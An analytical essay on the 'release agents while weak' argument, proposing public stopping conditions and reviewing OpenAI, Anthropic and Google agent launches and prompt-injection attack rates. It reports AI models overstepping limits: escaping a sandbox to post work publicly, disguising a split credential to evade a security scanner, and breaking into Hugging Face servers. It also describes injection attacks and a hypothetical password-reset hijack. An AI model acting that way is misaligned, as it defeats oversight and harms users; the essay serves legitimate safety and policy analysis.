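# Stopping conditions in the case for releasing AI agents early

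## The case for releasing AI agents while they are weak

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking buttons, running code, filling in forms or sending messages, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read. At a product launch, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described agents more loosely as systems that "can do work for you independently" (reported in Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). An agent usually uses the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but runs it in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop in which software sends the model a screenshot, the model reasons about what to do next, and it then issues a click, a scroll or some typing. This repeats until the model judges that the task is finished or that it needs something from the user.

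Anthropic released "computer use" for its model Claude as a public beta in October 2024. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a browser agent for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in the United States. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary tasks on a full desktop computer, people succeed a little over 70% of the time. The model behind Operator succeeded 38.1% of the time, and Claude, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, 14.9%. Both companies said their agents were error-prone, and both gave a safety reason for releasing them anyway. Their reasoning, the early-release argument, is that developers should release agents while models are weak, because failures then do little harm and developers can learn from them how to make stronger agents safe.

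The argument is a special case of what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems, learning from their use and adjusting before the next release. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) traced the idea to GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, attributes that caution to an outdated view that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that is generally smarter than humans) would arrive in one jump. The company now expects a series of steps, each of which prepares it for the next. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed this history, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If Brundage is right, iterative deployment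 can require holding a model back for a while. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, from December 2025, Altman called the strategy "the industry standard".

### Five premises

Anthropic gave the version for agents its clearest statement. In October 2024 the company judged it "likely better to introduce computer use now", while its models needed only the second grade of its safeguards (AI Safety Level 2), than to add the ability later to a model with much more serious risks. Written out in full, the reasoning needs five premises:

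1. Developers will build agents anyway, whatever any one company decides.
2. Some failures of agents appear only in real use.
3. The failures of weak agents are cheap.
4. Lessons from weak agents carry over to strong ones.
5. Adding agency for the first time to a strong model would be worse than adding it to a weak one.

The conclusion is that developers should release agents now.

No single document contains the whole argument. Anthropic stated that the stakes were still low (premise 3) and that late agency would be worse (premise 5), but left the rest implicit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in February 2023, OpenAI had argued for gaining experience with real systems (premise 2) and for letting society adjust "while the stakes are relatively low" (premise 3). It also preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one (a general form of premise 5). But the document was about AI as a whole,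 and OpenAI published it almost two years before releasing an agent. In March 2025, OpenAI restated the case for real-world testing and added that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one (premise 4).

The companies took longest to spell out premise 1, that agents are coming regardless. OpenAI had written in 2023 that society could not stop AGI development forever and should not want to. Anthropic made the claim explicitly about agents in August 2025, when it offered a browser agent to 1,000 subscribers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* calls browser-using AI "inevitable" and adds that such agents were already emerging. They were, partly because of Anthropic. When a company releases an agent because its rivals have, it gives other companies the same reason to release theirs.

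### The evidence for the premises

Premise 2 has good support. Before launching Operator, OpenAI had outside testers in twenty countries attack it, but asked them to avoid tasks that could do real damage, so some of them built mock websites and emails to attack instead. The *Operator System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the testers' findings may therefore not capture the worst risks.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation of a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. The model was told to speed up the training of a small language model and post the results only to the company's Slack. It instead followed the public benchmark's rules, which called for a submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment that should have kept it off the outside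 internet, and then posted its work publicly. OpenAI says its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured this kind of failure.

All of this happened inside the company, though, before any customer had the model. So premise 2 supports limited, closely watched use on realistic tasks. It doesn't establish how much further a release has to go before people stop learning anything new from it.

The evidence for premise 3 includes counts from OpenAI, which ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone 8 of them within minutes. The other 5 were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and they included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that having the agent ask for confirmation before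 consequential steps cut the risk by about 90%. Anthropic's anecdotes are milder. While staff were filming demonstrations, Claude stopped a screen recording and lost the footage, and another time it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone.

These agents did little harm partly because the models were weak and partly because the companies limited how the agents were used. Operator refused banking transactions, and on email sites it paused when the user looked away. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) advised developers to start with low-risk tasks. When OpenAI launched a broader product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, Altman told users to give it only the access that a task required, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reported. The harm can therefore grow if a developer either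 improves the model or loosens these limits.

The best test of premise 4 is prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the agent then follows. In one of Anthropic's trials, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. Across 123 test cases in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time with no defences and 11.2% with new ones. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that a year later Anthropic's initial test had become too easy, because no attack in it succeeded against three of the company's newer models. On a harder test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested in November 2025, and 3.8% against the later Opus 5, both without extra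 safeguards. Anthropic trains its models on a growing library of attacks, some of which come from monitoring real use. In this case, experience with weaker agents seems to have made stronger ones safer, although the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from real use and how much from the work of Anthropic's own attackers.

Other failures appear only in stronger agents. When a security scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using a login credential, the model split the credential in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them at the moment of use. OpenAI writes that earlier models would simply stop and return to the user when they met an obstacle like this. Developers could not have seen the workaround in those models, which lacked the persistence to produce it. OpenAI had allowed for this possibility in March 2025, when it called insights from earlier models "useful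 but not definitive". Premise 4 probably holds for failures that weak and strong agents share, but not for failures that only strong agents produce.

Anthropic's experience training Claude to use a computer gives premise 5 some support. The company trained Claude on just a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill generalised. They also describe computer use as mainly a way of letting a model apply abilities it already has. If both observations hold for other models, then a very capable chatbot needs only a little more training to become a very capable agent. Someone would add that training sooner or later, and the model would start using all of its abilities to act on the world at once.

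### The argument at its strongest

Together, the premises support a comparison between two futures. In the first, companies hold agents back until models are far more capable. Then one company gives in and releases a strong agent to users who have never supervised one, on websites that nobody has hardened against prompt injection, with engineers who have never handled an agent incident. In the second, companies release clumsy agents first. These agents make small mistakes, such as ordering the wrong lunch, and fall for crude tricks, while developers collect the attacks, build monitors and learn which actions need a person's approval. The second future contains more failures in its early years, but proponents of early release claim that these are the least harmful failures anyone will ever get to learn from.

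In this form the argument doesn't depend on agents being harmless, and early failures don't refute it because they are expected. Altman made the same case for ChatGPT agent, saying that it was important "to begin learning from contact with reality". The Decoder's observation that iterative deployment in general suits the company's commercial strategy is true but a weak objection, since a convenient argument can still be sound. The Decoder also made a stronger objection, that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some of the learning would almost certainly come from harm to real people.

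### Why the conclusion expires

That reply is about scale, and a little arithmetic makes it general. Over any period, the expected cost of an agent's failures is roughly

n × p × h

where n is the number of tasks people give it, p is the chance of a failure on each task, and h is the average harm when one occurs. Better training and better defences push p down. Expansion, meaning any step that gives agents more users, permissions, autonomy or connected systems, or puts a stronger model behind them, tends to push n and h up. Nothing guarantees that p falls fast enough to keep the product small.

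OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that the stakes grow as AI becomes more powerful. Four months later, it said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the new agent's wider tools and larger audience made its overall risk higher than Operator's, even with additional safeguards. Anthropic's browser agent went from 1,000 users to every paid plan in a year, and gained the ability to act without asking for approval each time. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). These models were in testing, so holding back a public release would not have prevented the break-in, but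 it was a more serious incident than the lost screen recording.

Premise 3 is therefore true only for a time, the low-stakes phase. When that phase ends, the remaining premises no longer establish the conclusion. The fact that tests miss some failures was a reason to release while those failures did little harm, but it becomes a reason for caution once they can do serious harm. Premise 5, that agency should not first be added to a strong model, matters less and less once agents are on the market, because agency has already been introduced.

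Premise 3 requires failures to do little damage in absolute terms, so it isn't enough for an agent to be weaker than its successor. Today's agent is always weaker than next year's, so a developer can say at every step that it is releasing while models are weak, even if the agent could do a great deal of damage.

A developer may have other reasons to continue. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI (quoted in Willison 2026). That may be a good reason, but it differs from the case for early release because it doesn't require failures to do little harm.

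### What a stopping condition contains

Since the argument has an expiry date, anyone who relies on it needs some way of telling when the date has come. A stopping condition does this job. It is a statement, made in advance, that a named observation will lead to a named halt or reversal of expansion. A complete one has six parts:

1. A measure: the quantity or kind of event that someone will watch.
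2. A threshold: the value or event that triggers the condition. Without one, every reading is compatible with carrying on.
3. An action: what the developer will then stop or undo, and how soon. A promise to "review" the situation does not count.
4. A judge: who decides whether the reading has crossed the threshold. If it is the developer alone, the decision rests with the party that loses money by stopping.
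5. A restart condition: what someone must show before expansion resumes. Without it, a pause of one afternoon would satisfy the promise.
6. Publication before the event, so that nobody can draw the threshold around a result that is already in.

As a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a developer could publish the following rules before launching a browser agent. Every month, an outside laboratory runs 1,000 new prompt injection attacks against the version customers use, decides which attacks succeeded, and publishes the count. If more than 10 succeed, the developer has 48 hours to make the agent ask for approval before every action. The agent returns to acting autonomously after two monthly tests in a row with fewer than 5 successes each. Each of these numbers is debatable, but anyone who read the monthly count could tell whether the developer had followed the rules.

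In August 2025, when attacks on its browser agent were succeeding 11.2% of the time, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to get such percentages "much closer to zero" before a wider release. This statement includes a measure, implies an action (holding back the wider release), and was published beforehand. But it sets no threshold, leaves Anthropic as the only judge, and doesn't cover what would happen if the rate rose again after the release. When general release came a year later, the success rate with all safeguards on was 0.3% against one model and zero against three others, which is clearly much closer to zero. But 3% would also have been much closer, and perhaps 6%, so an outsider could not have used the original statement to object to a release at 3%. Anthropic had also replaced the original test with a harder one, which is good practice in security testing but makes the comparison with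 11.2% less direct.

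## What developers said about when early release would end

Anthropic's phrase "much closer to zero" is vague, but few developers were more specific about when an agent could be released to more people. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published strategy statements, launch posts and system cards (reports on a model's tests and safeguards) for a series of agents. Several of these documents include a condition for widening access, but the main ones include none for narrowing it again if agents fail in ordinary use.

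If a company's launch documents give no plan for stopping, that shows only that the company didn't publish one where its customers would look first, and a single counterexample would disprove even that. Managers may have agreed on a number privately. Companies also state conditions in interviews and customer contracts, and they revise their web pages. For example, OpenAI added a section to Operator's system card almost seven weeks after publishing it. Companies' safety frameworks do set thresholds, mostly for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. The omission still matters because people outside a company can't check a threshold that only insiders know.

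### Statements about the whole strategy

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment "could shift" at some point, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". It gave examples of downsides, such as empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race. The statement has the form of a stopping condition, because it links a state of the world to a change of policy. But nobody measures the balance, and OpenAI didn't commit to any particular step if it shifted. A change of plans could mean slower releases, releases to fewer people or just different releases.

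In the same document, OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, when it should judge a model safe to release, and when it should "pull a model from production use". It also wanted independent audits before new releases and promised to say more about them later that year. A public standard for withdrawing a model would be very close to a stopping condition, but OpenAI didn't draft one or say how it would make these decisions until one existed.

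In its October 2024 post on computer use, Anthropic argued for introducing the capability at AI Safety Level 2, before models reached Level 3, partly because it "might exacerbate" the catastrophic risks the company expected at Levels 3 and 4. Anthropic never argued that agents should stop spreading after Level 3, though a reader could infer that the low-stakes phase ended there. The company therefore broke no promise when it began offering its browser agent to subscribers three months after first activating Level 3 in May 2025.

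Anthropic promised to "continuously evaluate and iterate on these safety measures" during the public beta. It added that its researchers would work with its safety teams at every stage so that new capabilities came with appropriate safeguards. These are sensible ways to run a beta, but neither sets an end point. The company could keep both promises through any number of incidents, as long as it adjusted something after each one.

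By March 2025, OpenAI was more concrete about what it might do if a model's risks became "unacceptable even relative to benefits". It might test the model in secure settings, deploy it in constrained environments or limit it to trusted users. It might also release technologies that the AI had developed while keeping the AI itself in-house. OpenAI committed to none of these restrictions, and firmly promised only to work hard on mitigations "so that the benefits of the model can be realized". Its fallback had shifted from changing its deployment plans, as in 2023, to looking for ways to make deployment possible.

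The 2025 document also helps explain why OpenAI would be reluctant to name a stopping point. The company argued that if progress is gradual, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". On that view, a halt reduces safety as well as revenue, because the developer stops learning. This is a reasonable argument against halting lightly, but it is also a reason to set the terms of a halt in advance, since a company that regards every release as a safety measure will find a safety reason for the next one.

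### Operator and its successors

In launch posts, developers faced the more practical question of who would get the product next. When Operator launched in January 2025, OpenAI planned to extend it beyond its most expensive plan "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". Because of gaps in its outside testing, OpenAI also wanted to watch a small group of users closely and strengthen the safeguards before a broader release. Together these statements amount to a condition for expansion, but it depends on the company's own confidence, which outsiders cannot observe.

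OpenAI had measurements it could have used instead. It had collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that worked on earlier versions of the model, and the final model was still susceptible to 23% of them, compared with 62% without mitigations. A manual review found only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it. When an action called for the user's confirmation, the agent asked for it 92% of the time on average. OpenAI could have said, for instance, that it would not give the next group of subscribers access until the model was susceptible to only 5% of a new set of scenarios.

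Operator's system card contains one hard rule, which comes from OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or below, after mitigations, for persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Operator completed 1% of the tasks in a test of biological tooling, for example, which counted as low risk. The rule has a threshold and a consequence, but it has little to do with the failures that early release was supposed to teach developers about, such as an agent emailing the wrong person.

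In March 2025, OpenAI gave selected developers access to the model behind Operator to build into their own software. OpenAI said this was riskier in several ways. The model had less experience outside a browser, and developers could rewrite its standing instructions, which made it easier to get the model to break its rules. A successful prompt injection could do more damage on someone's own computer, and fraudsters could run the model at greater volume. OpenAI added checks, an isolated starter environment and more monitoring, and it recommended human oversight. None of this violated the January condition, which applied to the number of subscribers on ChatGPT's plans and did not restrict which other systems an agent could connect to.

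The wider consumer release came in July 2025, when OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and offered it to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, with businesses and schools to follow. OpenAI described stronger controls and a new bug bounty, but it also judged the new agent's overall risk to be higher. In the launch post, it didn't mention the January condition or name the results that had made it confident. It may have had good grounds, but it had never said what would count as grounds, so nobody could have shown that it was releasing too soon.

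OpenAI also expected to keep adjusting "the amount of oversight required from the user" to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. A developer that finds its agent unreliable could respond by requiring more supervision. But people buy agents in order to supervise less, so making an agent more useful favors reducing supervision, and OpenAI's post sets no level of failure at which the company would restore it.

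In October 2025 OpenAI released a web browser, Atlas, with the agent built in. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) states that the agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and that it paused on sensitive sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching. The company warned that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". It offered the agent in preview to three paid plans and promised versions of the browser for Windows and mobile phones soon, without attaching any safety condition to them. OpenAI has since deprecated Atlas, with a notice that points to newer products and mentions no safety problem.

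OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two months after the launch, describes what the company did when the Atlas agent failed. OpenAI had trained an attacker model by trial and error to write prompt injections and test them against a simulation of the agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says it trained a new version of the agent against this class of attack and shipped it to all users. It expects to repeat the cycle indefinitely, because prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

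Patching is a defensible response. Makers of ordinary browsers don't withdraw them whenever a researcher finds a security hole, and OpenAI's own attacker had found this one first. A rule that halted the product after every successful attack would keep it permanently offline. A more useful rule would halt it when patching isn't working, for example when attacks succeed above a certain rate, a fix takes longer than a certain number of days, or customers lose money in more than a handful of cases. OpenAI set no such limits in its account. If the problem will never be fully solved, the company must accept some level of failure, and it has not told its users what that level is.

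### Google's gradual approach

Google described its early agents in similar terms. *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, a December 2024 post by Pichai and the leaders of Google DeepMind, introduced Project Mariner, an experimental browser agent for a group of trusted testers. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, and it asked for confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as purchases. The company called its approach "exploratory and gradual" and cited risk assessments, outside experts and an internal safety committee. It hoped to learn from the testers so that it could make its agents "more widely available in products in the future".

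That sentence allows for the possibility that testers might show Google how to improve the agent before more people use it, but the post doesn't address what would happen if they showed that access should not expand. The word "gradual" describes the size of the steps, and a company can expand access in small steps for years without saying which finding would make it stop.

In January 2026 Google added an agentic feature called auto browse to Chrome, its main browser. According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, auto browse can use the company's password manager for tasks that require signing in, if the user permits it. In its account of the security design for agents in Chrome, Google calls prompt injection the main new threat to all agentic browsers and an "open challenge". It proposes layers of defence, including a separate check on each of the agent's actions, to make attacks "difficult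 and costly". Like OpenAI, Google says it aims to reduce the risk but gives no figure for how much risk would be too much.

Even a precise condition for expansion no longer applies once a company has widened access. If attackers then improve or a new model behaves worse than the old one, the condition does not require the company to restrict access again.

### The attack rates for Claude in Chrome

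Anthropic came closest to an outside check, because it published a measurement at most stages as it widened access to its browser agent. It began the August 2025 pilot with the 11.2% attack success rate described above. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to people, new defences had cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Before general release, the company wanted to lower the overall rate, fix some vulnerabilities and widen the range of attacks it was considering.

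In November 2025 Anthropic opened the agent to every subscriber on its Max plan. By then it was using a different test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, the attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 and between 1.9% and 2.4% of the time against three other models. The improvement was probably real and not a result of the change of test, because the new attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time against Sonnet 4 with the older safeguards, close to the 11.2% from August. Anthropic said that the improvement had informed its decision to expand.

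Anthropic added in the same post that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". Its actions suggest that it considered a rate of 11.2% acceptable for 1,000 volunteers but too high for a general release, and 1.4% acceptable for everyone on the Max plan. There may have been a rate between these figures at which Anthropic would have refused a wider release, but outsiders can only guess at it.

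Access widened again the following month, when the beta opened to all paid plans on December 18, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). On the same day, the extension gained a connection to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and users could start browser tasks from Claude's desktop app. A later version of Anthropic's safety guide reports an attack rate below 0.08% with Opus 4.8 on an internal test that combines known techniques. General availability followed in August 2026, with results from the harder test mentioned earlier.

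| Step | Who had access | Attacks used in the test | Success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 test cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) to 2.4% (Haiku 4.5) |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, general release | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% (three models) and 0.3% (Fable 5) |

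In a retest not included in the table, Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 against the new attacks in August 2026, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Of the attacks that reached the model, 16.7% succeeded, compared with 1.4% in November. The runs also differed in that the model used extended thinking only in the later one and Anthropic had changed how it graded the results. Even so, the gap suggests that the low November figure depended heavily on the attacks available at the time.

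Suppose that Anthropic had promised in August 2025 to keep the agent in its pilot until attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. It would have met that condition in November, and very similar protections would have failed it badly on the later test. Thresholds can still be useful, but a developer should say in advance how often someone will renew the attacks, and what happens to existing users when an agent that passed the old test fails the new one. Anthropic renews the attacks by adding every successful one to its training library, but it has published no rule for what happens to existing users.

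The fall in the attack success rate has to be weighed against the growing number of people exposed. Between the pilot and general release, the rate dropped from 11.2% to at most 0.3%, a factor of at least 37. If the tests were comparable and each user met as many attacks as before, a 0.3% rate would lead to as many successful attacks as in the pilot once about 37,000 people were using the agent. Anthropic's paid plans almost certainly have many more subscribers than that, although not all of them will use the extension, and the true rate for the newest models may be well below 0.3%. Anthropic also checked the attacks that succeeded in 2026 and found that all were of low severity. The expected harm may therefore have fallen, but confirming this would require the number of users and the severity of the harm to them, as well as the published rate.

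Over the same year, Anthropic gave the agent more freedom. In the pilot, users had to choose an experimental setting to let it act without approval. By August 2026, automatic approval was the default in the extension's new side panel, with a classifier blocking actions that looked unsafe. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says that Claude still asks before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as making a purchase, and that these measures "cannot eliminate" the risk. Better defences are a legitimate reason to grant more autonomy, but Anthropic's original aim concerned wider availability, and it had published no comparable target for removing approvals.

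### What critics asked for at the time

Some critics at the time thought the products should not have launched at all. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" when Anthropic announced its pilot. He had trouble imagining how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection, which would mean no successful attacks. If prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, as OpenAI later said, this standard would probably keep browser agents off the market permanently. Developers can reasonably reject a standard that email would also fail because of phishing, but they should then give their users a different threshold.

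Willison's response to Atlas two months later was closer to a condition that a product could meet. Willison wrote that the risks of browser agents still felt "insurmountably high" and that trust would have to wait until security researchers had given the products "a very thorough beating". OpenAI's main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent at all times. Relying on outside researchers would add the independent judge that the companies' own conditions lacked, but Willison didn't say what result would count as passing.

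In July 2025, a week after ChatGPT agent came out, an online critique of its tests and safeguards, titled *ChatGPT Agent*, faulted OpenAI for saying nothing about misalignment, the risk that an AI acts against its developers' intentions. The critique called the capabilities that would trigger safeguards against misalignment "ambiguous" and said the main one seemed to be autonomy, which OpenAI did not appear to measure. It added that if OpenAI claimed to have the security controls its policy required, the claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

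The complaint about measurement may be slightly overstated. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of agents on an MIT website, lists several tests under autonomy, including software engineering benchmarks and interview questions for OpenAI research engineers. But these tests measure skill at programming and research. A model might do well on them and still ask for help at every obstacle, or do worse and continue without asking. The objection about triggers still holds, because outsiders can't tell when an agent has too much autonomy if the company hasn't settled what it means by the term.

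### A trigger in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI had made a much more definite commitment in its 2018 Charter, though for another purpose. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

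The clause shows that OpenAI could attach a number, a time period and an action to a promise about an uncertain future, although it doesn't concern agents that make mistakes. The table compares it with the closest thing to a stopping condition in each of the other statements. All six were public in advance, so the table compares only the other five parts.

| Statement | Measure | Threshold | Action | Judge | Restart condition |
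|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | A rival's chance of building AGI | Above 50% within two years, as a typical case | Stop competing and start assisting | None named | None |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Balance of upsides and downsides | None | Change deployment plans, direction unstated | None named | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Safety level that models require | Level 3, by implication | None | None named | None |
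| OpenAI, Operator, January 2025 | Its own confidence | None | Hold back wider access | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Risks relative to benefits | "Unacceptable", undefined | Mitigate, possibly restrict access | None named | Successful mitigation, undefined |
| Anthropic, Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Success rate of attacks | None | Hold back wider release, by implication | Anthropic, by implication | None |

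The Charter's clause depends on a rival's chance of success, which nobody can observe directly, and OpenAI could avoid the obligation by deciding that the rival wasn't safety-conscious enough. The wording is also hedged, since it gives only what a typical trigger "might be". Still, outsiders could at least argue about whether the odds had passed 50%. They have no similar way to argue about whether OpenAI was confident in Operator, and Anthropic set no threshold for its attack rate, the best measure in the table.

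OpenAI's more recent statements are even less precise. In the principles Altman published in April 2026, the company said it was expanding its strategy of iterative deployment because society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". The news site index.vn, which quoted the passage, noted that the new document doesn't mention stepping aside for another project. One of the five principles, adaptability, explicitly reserves the company's right to change course, according to The Decoder. Altman's example was that OpenAI may eventually have to weigh giving people more power through AI against making society more resilient. As in 2023, OpenAI left open the possibility of restricting its releases but named no event that would require it to.

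## What "low stakes" means and how its end could be recognised

Before a developer can name the event that would end early release, it has to say what was low about the stakes in the first place. Developers have used the phrase, or something close to it, for at least four conditions:

1. The model lacks dangerous abilities. Anthropic relied on this in October 2024, when it tied the timing of computer use to its models' safety level.
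2. Each action is small or easy to undo. OpenAI's count of Operator's errors, most of which a user could reverse within minutes, concerns this condition.
3. The agent reaches few people and few systems. Google's trusted testers and Anthropic's 1,000 pilot users kept the stakes low in this way.
4. Society can still change course. OpenAI's hope in 2023 that institutions would adjust to AI in time assumes that their adjustments can still make a difference.

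These conditions often hold together, but one can fail while another still holds. Suppose that a company connects a weak agent to two million email accounts. The agent can read, send and delete messages, but it loses track of long tasks and could not write working malware. An attacker emails every account with hidden instructions to forward any password-reset message to an outside address and delete the original. If the agent obeys in 1% of the accounts, the attacker can take over 20,000 people's accounts on other services. The attack works even with a weak agent because the attacker supplies the plan and the agent only has to forward and delete emails.

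The company could truthfully say that its model was weak, that forwarding one message is a minor act (although nobody can unsend it), and that it switched the agent off within the hour, after which customers went back to reading their own mail. The stakes were high only because the company had connected so many accounts.

Counting users can also understate exposure. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no customers were involved, so exposure measured this way would have been zero.

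By late 2026 some products no longer met either the first or the third condition. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first OpenAI model rated Critical for cybersecurity. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers within days. Anyone who still calls the stakes low for such a model must mean that its safeguards keep each action minor, or that OpenAI could withdraw it in time.

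| What is low | Possible sign that it no longer is | The email agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's dangerous abilities | It passes tests of skills such as breaking into computers | Low |
| Harm per action | Users cannot undo a large share of its errors | Fairly low |
| Exposure | Connected accounts and systems exceed a set number | High |
| Difficulty of changing course | Switching it off would interrupt essential work | Low at first |

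The last row is the hardest to monitor, because dependence builds up without any incident. If businesses let the email agent handle their orders for three years and stop employing the people who used to do that work, switching the agent off within the hour is no longer realistic. A developer could test for this by withdrawing the agent from a few willing customers for a day and seeing what stops working.

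### Christiano's definition

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, defines the term more exactly. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to misbehave, they can correct it before anything irreversibly bad happens.

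The formal version uses three quantities. An AI makes T decisions in a row. The largest difference that any one of them can make to the outcome, supposing that the AI behaves well from then on, is ρ (rho). The delay before developers can train the AI on what has happened, counted in decisions, is k. The goal is for the AI's total result to fall short of a perfectly aligned AI's by no more than a constant multiple of

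ρ × k × √T

The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

The hope behind early release is that the AI's average shortfall per decision will fall as it makes more decisions. Because of the square root, if ρ and k stay fixed and the AI makes 100 times as many decisions, the limit on its total shortfall rises only tenfold, so the limit on the average falls to a tenth. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler training problems than those neural networks pose. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

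Developers usually use "low stakes" more loosely than Christiano does. They point to the model's weakness, whereas his definition doesn't mention capability. They also describe typical errors, such as a lost recording or a misdirected email, while ρk concerns the worst that could happen before anyone can correct it. Christiano's condition requires that all the world's AI systems together be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people. He adopted it as a simplifying assumption, to separate finding a good training objective from preventing catastrophes, and did not claim that deployed AI meets it.

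Under this definition, giving the email agent to more users can raise the stakes even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the agent makes 10 decisions a day in each account, engineers need three days to correct a fault, and a single decision can do at most $100 of damage. With 1,000 accounts, the agent makes 30,000 decisions before the correction, and ρk is $3 million. With two million accounts, it makes 60 million decisions, and ρk is $6 billion. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume every decision does the maximum damage. But a developer could estimate these inputs for its own product and compare the result with what it could afford to pay in compensation. Fixing faults faster would also lower the figure, so OpenAI's rapid patching of Atlas would count in its favour.

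A low ρk doesn't make a system safe. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards force every big change to happen slowly, but AI still does great harm because people cannot understand what it is doing. Things get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which alarms anyone, and society gradually loses its ability to change course.

### The ASL-2 marker

Anthropic's case for computer use contains one marker that an outsider could look up: its models then needed only AI Safety Level 2 safeguards. Anthropic assessed the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its new computer use skill, against the severe threats in its safety policy and found that it remained at that level. Like any good marker, this finding was public and came before the release.

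The marker is less suitable in what it measures. Level 2 includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also includes defences against opportunistic theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Level 3 strengthens both kinds of protection against sophisticated attackers other than states. A model that is no use to someone building a weapon could still forward 20,000 people's password resets. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its main concerns about computer use were present-day harms, and its safety levels were not designed to track those.

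In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections. It had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but it had not reached a conclusion about Opus 4. It called the step a precaution that would let it refine the protections before they became necessary. Anthropic summarises its policy as requiring the higher level whenever a model reaches a capability threshold or the company has not yet shown that the model is sufficiently far below one. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

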